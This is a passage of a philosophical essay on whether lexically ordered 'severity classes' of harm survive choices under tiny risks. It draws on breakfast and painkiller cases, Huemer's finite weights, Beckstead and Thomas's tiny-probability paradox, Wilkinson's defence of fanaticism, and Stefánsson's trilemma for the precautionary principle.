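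These calculations also take time. Before spending an hour on research, Brown might spend a minute estimating what the hour is worth, but he would first have to decide whether the estimate is worth the minute. He can avoid repeating this process by setting an upper limit on the value of research. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses such a limit to decide when to stop a medical trial. If even perfect information would not be worth the cost of continuing, the researchers can stop without calculating the value of the next batch of data. Brown could likewise establish once that no breakfast research is worth more than half of 10⁻¹² per bowl, and apply that limit to every similar choice.

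He still has to trust the limit without investigating it, and at some point stop thinking without having shown that it was the right time to stop. Every agent with limited time has to do the same. An Archimedean agent can accept this if the most it could lose by stopping too early is small compared with the enjoyment of getting on with breakfast. Someone with severity classes can't accept it for that reason, because no loss in the top class is small compared with that enjoyment.

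## Whether the result counts against severity classes

Critics often treat the verdicts about breakfast and painkillers as a refutation of severity classes. Their argument goes like this:

1. If one harm belongs to a higher severity class than another, then a difference in the probability of the graver harm overrides any amount of a lesser good, even if nobody could ever measure the difference.
2. No sound theory of value has that consequence.
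3. So no harm belongs to a higher severity class than another.

The first premise requires the agent to satisfy order and independence as well as rank outcomes, so someone could keep the severity classes and give up one of those axioms, for example by adopting a threshold or a tolerance. The second premise relies on intuitions about cases, which are also what led people to severity classes. Someone who finds it obvious that no number of dust specks outweighs a torture can fairly ask why they should give up that intuition rather than the ones that support the premise.

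### Stubbed toes in distant galaxies

*Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* includes an argument, adapted from Huemer, that does more than set one intuition against another. Sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe seems better than a one in N chance of preventing one torture, where N is finite but far larger than even 3^^^3. Suppose the same choice comes up in N galaxies, none of which can affect the others. What happens in a distant galaxy shouldn't change which option is better here, so sparing the toes is better in each galaxy and therefore in all of them together. But taking the other option in every galaxy would prevent one torture on average. Enough stubbed toes therefore outweigh a torture.

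If the chances are independent, the other option has only a 63 per cent chance of preventing at least one torture. With ten times as many galaxies, the chance rises above 99.99 per cent, and the argument works just as well.

Someone with severity classes can answer that the tiny chance of preventing a torture is better even in a single galaxy. This is consistent, but critics find it absurd. An agent with a difference tolerance instead spares the toes when it considers one galaxy, because one in N is far below its tolerance, and prevents the torture when it considers all the galaxies at once. Its choice then depends on how many galaxies it considers, although nothing in the others makes any difference here. So if we want the ordinary verdict about tiny risks and also want to ignore galaxies we can't affect, we have to let the toes outweigh the torture.

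### Finite weights at breakfast

Huemer accepts that kind of conclusion because his solution to the problem of risk gives even the gravest violation a finite weight W and multiplies it by the violation's probability p. He measures W by how much of some simple good would outweigh a violation that is certain to occur.

This resolves the case of the two struggling artists, which was a problem for risk thresholds. Assuming that a second masterpiece would be worth as much as the first, each gift and the pair are right if a 9 per cent chance of a masterpiece is worth more than what $10,000 would do for the poor, and wrong if it is worth less. No act becomes right or wrong because of an earlier, unrelated act.

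It does much less for Brown. Let W be the number of breakfasts that would have to become one unit less crunchy to be as bad as the destruction of the universe. When Brown was 51 per cent confident that granola was the riskier bowl, the expected difference in risk was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He may eat the granola, which is one unit crunchier, only if

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × W < 1, or W < 5 × 10¹³.

Eight billion people eat that many breakfasts in about 17 years. Anyone who thinks the end of the universe would be worse than 17 years of slightly duller breakfasts has to conclude that Brown should eat the cereal. When he knew who owned the granola maker, the expected difference was only 9 × 10⁻¹⁹. The limit on W is then about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ breakfasts, which eight billion people would eat in about 380,000 years. The end of the universe still seems worse than slightly duller breakfasts for that long.

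On these figures, an Archimedean theory gives the same verdict that was supposed to discredit severity classes. The two views differ when the stakes are smaller or the risk is smaller still. A death is finitely worse than a headache, so Huemer's theory permits driving to the pharmacy. And if the bowls differed in risk by only 10⁻³⁰, the worst outcome would have to be as bad as losing the crunchiness of 10³⁰ breakfasts, enough to feed eight billion people for more than twenty million times the age of the universe. Brown could then reasonably choose the granola.

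Finite weights have a drawback too, since they let enough of a lesser good outweigh even a certain violation. Huemer thinks justice and individual rights can still matter a great deal, and that other goods would outweigh them only in extreme circumstances. He doubts anyone has evidence for a stronger priority than that. But a choice between torture and 3^^^3 dust specks is an extreme circumstance, and Brown introduced severity classes to avoid choosing the torture in that case.

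### Moving a harm to another class

Brown replied that absurd verdicts show we have sorted the harms wrongly. If it seems wrong for a slight risk of universal destruction to settle what he eats, he wrote, then we have misidentified a severity class in imagining the case, and the classes are still coherent.

This works well in some cases. If we find it absurd to stay at home for life to avoid a broken leg, we can conclude that broken legs belong in the same class as visits to friends, which is plausible anyway. The correction is harder to accept for deaths and headaches, because putting them in one class means that some number of headaches is worse than a death.

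It is also hard to know when to stop merging classes. For any two classes, we can describe a choice between gaining a vast amount of the lesser good and avoiding a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of the graver harm. If the verdict seems absurd, then on Brown's reply we should merge the two classes. We can do the same with the next pair, until only one class is left and the theory is Archimedean. Brown's reply therefore lets us keep only classes whose verdicts we can accept at every probability, however small.

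Brown seems willing to accept them for universal destruction, since he granted that if he had a real reason to think cereal was riskier, it should decide what he eats for breakfast. In the 2026 discussion of *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, a participant called Elif accepted them for pain. Elif divides pain into five levels, each with priority over the one below, and would rather prevent a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of one second at the highest level than 10¹⁰⁰ years at the level below.

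Elif added that in a real body, long pain wears people down and becomes more intense, so we imagine something worse than the example allows. The example has to treat those years as a series of separate short pains, none of which affects the next. That reasonably explains why the choice looks so terrible, but the separate pains would still fill vastly more time than the universe has existed. All of that suffering counts for less than a risk of something that will almost certainly not happen.

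Defenders of such priorities often appeal to a different thought experiment, in which you must live through every life in the world, one after another. Many people think they would refuse seventy years of the worst possible torture however much happiness followed, even if they were perfectly rational. But the torture in this example is certain, and someone who refuses it could still accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of it to escape a lifetime of toothache. The thought experiment therefore supports the ranking of outcomes that are certain, but not what severity classes require under risk.

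### When a lesser harm might turn out worse

Brown concedes that even a short torture might break its victim permanently. Extending this point to lesser harms gives him a better answer to some of these examples. Suppose the top class contains only permanent ruin of that kind, and each harm has the following illustrative chance of leading to it.

| Harm | Chance of permanent ruin | Number of cases equal to one certain ruin |
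|---|---|---|
| Fifty years of torture | 1 | 1 |
| One day of torture | 0.1 | 10 |
| Broken arm | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| Broken toe | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| Papercut | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion |
| Dust speck | 10⁻¹³ | 10 trillion |

Every harm on the list can now be traded off against every other at a finite rate. At least for choices under uncertainty, this answers the commenter who imagined shortening the torture a nanosecond at a time. Each nanosecond removed lowers the chance of ruin very slightly, and no step turns a harm that matters infinitely into one that doesn't.

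But the exchange rates also apply to dust specks. If ten trillion specks are as bad in expectation as one ruined life, then 3^^^3 specks are far worse than fifty years of torture for one person, and Brown has to choose the torture. Even if each speck had only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of ruining a life, 3^^^3 specks would still ruin unimaginably many. He can avoid this by stipulating that no speck has further effects, which is fair in a thought experiment but is true of no real speck.

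The concession also changes how lesser harms compare. One of Brown's critics observed that a million broken toes are clearly worse than one broken arm, but in the table they rank as worse because they carry a hundred thousand times as much expected ruin. Pain affects the ranking only when the expected ruin is exactly equal. A papercut with a one in a billion chance of a ruinous infection would therefore be worse than a month of agonising toothache that was certain to do no lasting harm.

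### Hot water

The same uncertainty helps with a puzzle that another participant put to Elif. Suppose the boundary between the two highest levels of pain is exactly one minute with a hand in 53 °C water. You can either spare eight billion people 59.9 seconds of this or remove a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance that one person suffers it for 60.1 seconds. The extra fifth of a second puts that one person's pain in the higher class, so an agent who is certain of the boundary has to let the eight billion suffer. Elif had earlier compared the boundary to the point at which an overloaded bridge collapses, but replied "Still thinking about it" when pressed on this choice.

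Nobody could know such a boundary to a tenth of a second, and it would differ from person to person. If each of the eight billion has even a one in a billion chance of crossing into the higher level within 59.9 seconds, sparing them prevents eight cases of top-level pain in expectation. Removing the other risk prevents at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of a case. The agent should therefore spare the eight billion, and this follows from the severity classes themselves.

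The same reasoning applies to the challenge about ten years of annoying pain. Over ten years, someone in constant mild pain is far more likely than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to have at least a tenth of a second of excruciating pain because of it, perhaps from a complication that nobody noticed in time. An agent with severity classes should then take the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance and avoid the ten years. Examples with absurdly small probabilities thus lose much of their force when we describe the lesser harm realistically, rather than insisting that it is certain to stay in its class. The drive to the pharmacy is different, because one in a hundred million is a realistic risk, and a headache may well be less likely than that to turn into something as grave as a death.

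Elif later suggested a compromise in which enough milder pain can outweigh more severe pain at every level except the highest, though the amount needed rises more and more steeply with severity. Elif then has only one boundary to defend, but has also conceded that pains can feel entirely different in kind and still be weighed against each other. Archimedeans think the same is true of pains on either side of the last boundary.

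### Do Archimedean theories escape?

A theory that lets small chances of great harms settle everyday choices looks fanatical, but Archimedean theories have trouble with small chances as well. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), imagine someone on their deathbed who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a swap for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The next swap gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and costs a tenth of one per cent of the remaining chance, so each one looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years and works with probability

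0.999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻²².

The person almost certainly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of risky choice is reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unwelcome. A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of something enormous above a sure thing, however good. A timid theory at some point ranks avoiding a slight increase in risk above an arbitrarily large gain. Under a non-transitive theory, every swap is an improvement but the last ticket is not better than the first.

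Huemer's finite weights are reckless if there is no limit to how much good or harm is possible. If a death is as bad as a hundred million headaches, then a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of preventing more than 10¹⁰⁸ headaches is better than certainly saving a life. We could avoid this by putting a ceiling on value, so that additional headaches count for less and less. But then values are no longer Archimedean, and the theory becomes timid near the ceiling. Someone who already has 99.9999 per cent of the greatest possible value would refuse any gain that carried more than a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything.

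Hayden Wilkinson argued in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. His main argument resembles the devil's swaps. If a large enough increase in value always makes up for a slight drop in probability, and betterness is transitive, then any chance, however small, is better than a modest certainty if the value at stake is large enough. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to refuse one of the trades. Wilkinson adds that opponents of fanaticism must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings may also depend on how well life went in ancient India. For instance, if value has a ceiling, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how close the world's total value already is to that ceiling, and the total includes the lives of everyone who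 has ever lived.

This defence does little to help severity classes, which have both faults wherever a choice crosses the boundary between classes. An agent with severity classes gives up any amount of enjoyment for a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe, as a reckless agent would, and turns down any amount of enjoyment to avoid a minute increase in the risk of one, as a timid agent would. Wilkinson objects to his opponents' sensitivity to tiny differences, and the critics in Brown's thread made the same complaint.

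### Tiny chances and tiny differences

A tiny chance of an enormous value differs slightly from a tiny difference between two chances. The person with the devil's last ticket has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly get nothing. Someone choosing between a catastrophe risk of 0.01 and one of 0.01 + 10⁻¹² has nearly the same prospects either way. If we dislike recklessness because reckless people almost always lose what they stake, we have less reason to object when Brown gives up a little crunchiness.

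Under expected utility, raising a risk from zero to 10⁻¹² reduces an option's value by as much as raising it from 0.01 to 0.01 + 10⁻¹², whether the theory is Archimedean or has severity classes. The remedies treat the two increases differently. A de minimis threshold ignores the first, because the whole risk is tiny, but still counts the second, because it is a difference between two larger risks.

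The theories differ more clearly in how large the stakes must be. An Archimedean agent acts on a tiny probability only when something huge depends on it, such as the end of the universe or 10¹⁰⁸ headaches. For an agent with severity classes, one death or a tenth of a second of agony is enough. Archimedeans therefore can't use the breakfast example against severity classes without it counting against their own view too, but they can use the drive to the pharmacy. They can also still defend the second premise of the original argument as stated, because on their theory enough of a lesser good always outweighs a tiny difference in risk. But they then have to accept the certain loss of a life in exchange for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of preventing headaches.

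### Precaution as a severity class

Some people in environmental policy also defend lexicographic utilities as a way to make sense of the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration's version of the principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is too vague to settle most decisions. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no coherent decision rule could capture the principle. The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches replied in 2021, and Daniel Steel and Bartha in 2023, that the principle requires maximising lexicographic expected utility.

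Stefánsson (2024) explains in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that the basic lexical utility model minimises the probability of catastrophe before considering ordinary costs and benefits, like the investor who minimises the probability of ruin before considering wealth. Peterson's argument assumes that some ordinary benefit can make up for some appreciable increase in the chance of catastrophe, but in this model no ordinary benefit can.

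Defenders of the lexicographic model recommend it partly on practical grounds. In many urgent decisions, nobody can give precise probabilities or put a price on the catastrophe, so costs and benefits can't be compared exactly. Steel and Bartha think the model may be a good enough approximation to give better results in practice, even if it is not quite right in theory.

Stefánsson's objection concerns the threshold at which a bad outcome becomes a catastrophe. Suppose a government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 9,999, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then an unreliable expert predicts 10,000. The government can't rule this out entirely, so the possibility of one more patient means that no economic gain,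 however large, could justify staying open.

We could avoid this by making the threshold vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, but then the government's preferences could form a cycle. Imagine a long series of policies, each of which leads to one more patient and a larger economic gain than the one before. Each policy is better than the one before it, but the first is better than the final one, because the final one is plainly catastrophic.

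We might say instead that for some neighbouring policies it is indeterminate which is better. If the government may then choose either, it may still go round the cycle one step at a time. If it may choose neither, it is paralysed, because even not locking down is one of the options. So Stefánsson's trilemma is that the model gives extreme weight to the smallest difference in value, permits cycles, or leads to paralysis.

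Permission to choose either looks like the least damaging of these. An agent that compares whole plans can avoid cycling among the options even if each step is permissible on its own. Stefánsson replies that a public policy should depend on the merits of the alternatives, so a government's earlier commitment can't make an otherwise permissible policy wrong.

Brown's point about uncertain boundaries removes the sudden jump but not the extreme verdict. Suppose the real catastrophe is the collapse of the hospitals, and the chance of it rises steadily from zero at 9,000 patients to certainty at 11,000. Each patient after the first 9,000 adds one in 2,000 to the risk. The 10,000th patient no longer adds more risk than the ones just before it, but no economic gain could justify allowing even a 9,001st patient. And if the chance of collapse is never exactly zero, no economic gain could justify allowing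 even one patient.

Stefánsson allows that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, may differ in kind from everything short of them, but the trilemma then applies to their probability. Before the physics laboratory CERN tested the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, because nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks the review was right but that nobody could be entirely certain of it, so under the strict rule CERN should have abandoned the experiment whatever its benefits. CERN might have replied that discoveries in physics could also lower the risk of extinction, and the choice would then depend on which tiny effect was larger. With a de minimis threshold, one more professor's dissent could move the risk from just below the threshold to just above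 it. Stefánsson extends this criticism to Lee-Stronach's threshold and to Smith's limit on abnormality, because both are precise. If the threshold is vague, we get cycles or paralysis again.

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, revisits Peterson's original argument. Peterson assumed that we can always say which of two outcomes is more likely, but the precautionary principle might be most useful when we can't. Stewart therefore relaxes that assumption and the assumption that we can always compare values.

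Stefánsson describes the drawbacks in the trilemma as theoretical, because his examples require unrealistically exact predictions and unusual series of options. He thinks the model may often do better in practice than ordinary expected utility. Its main convenience is that a government needn't decide how much a catastrophe matters or how large the difference in risk is. But the government still has to know which policy makes the catastrophe less likely, and Brown doesn't know this about granola and cereal.
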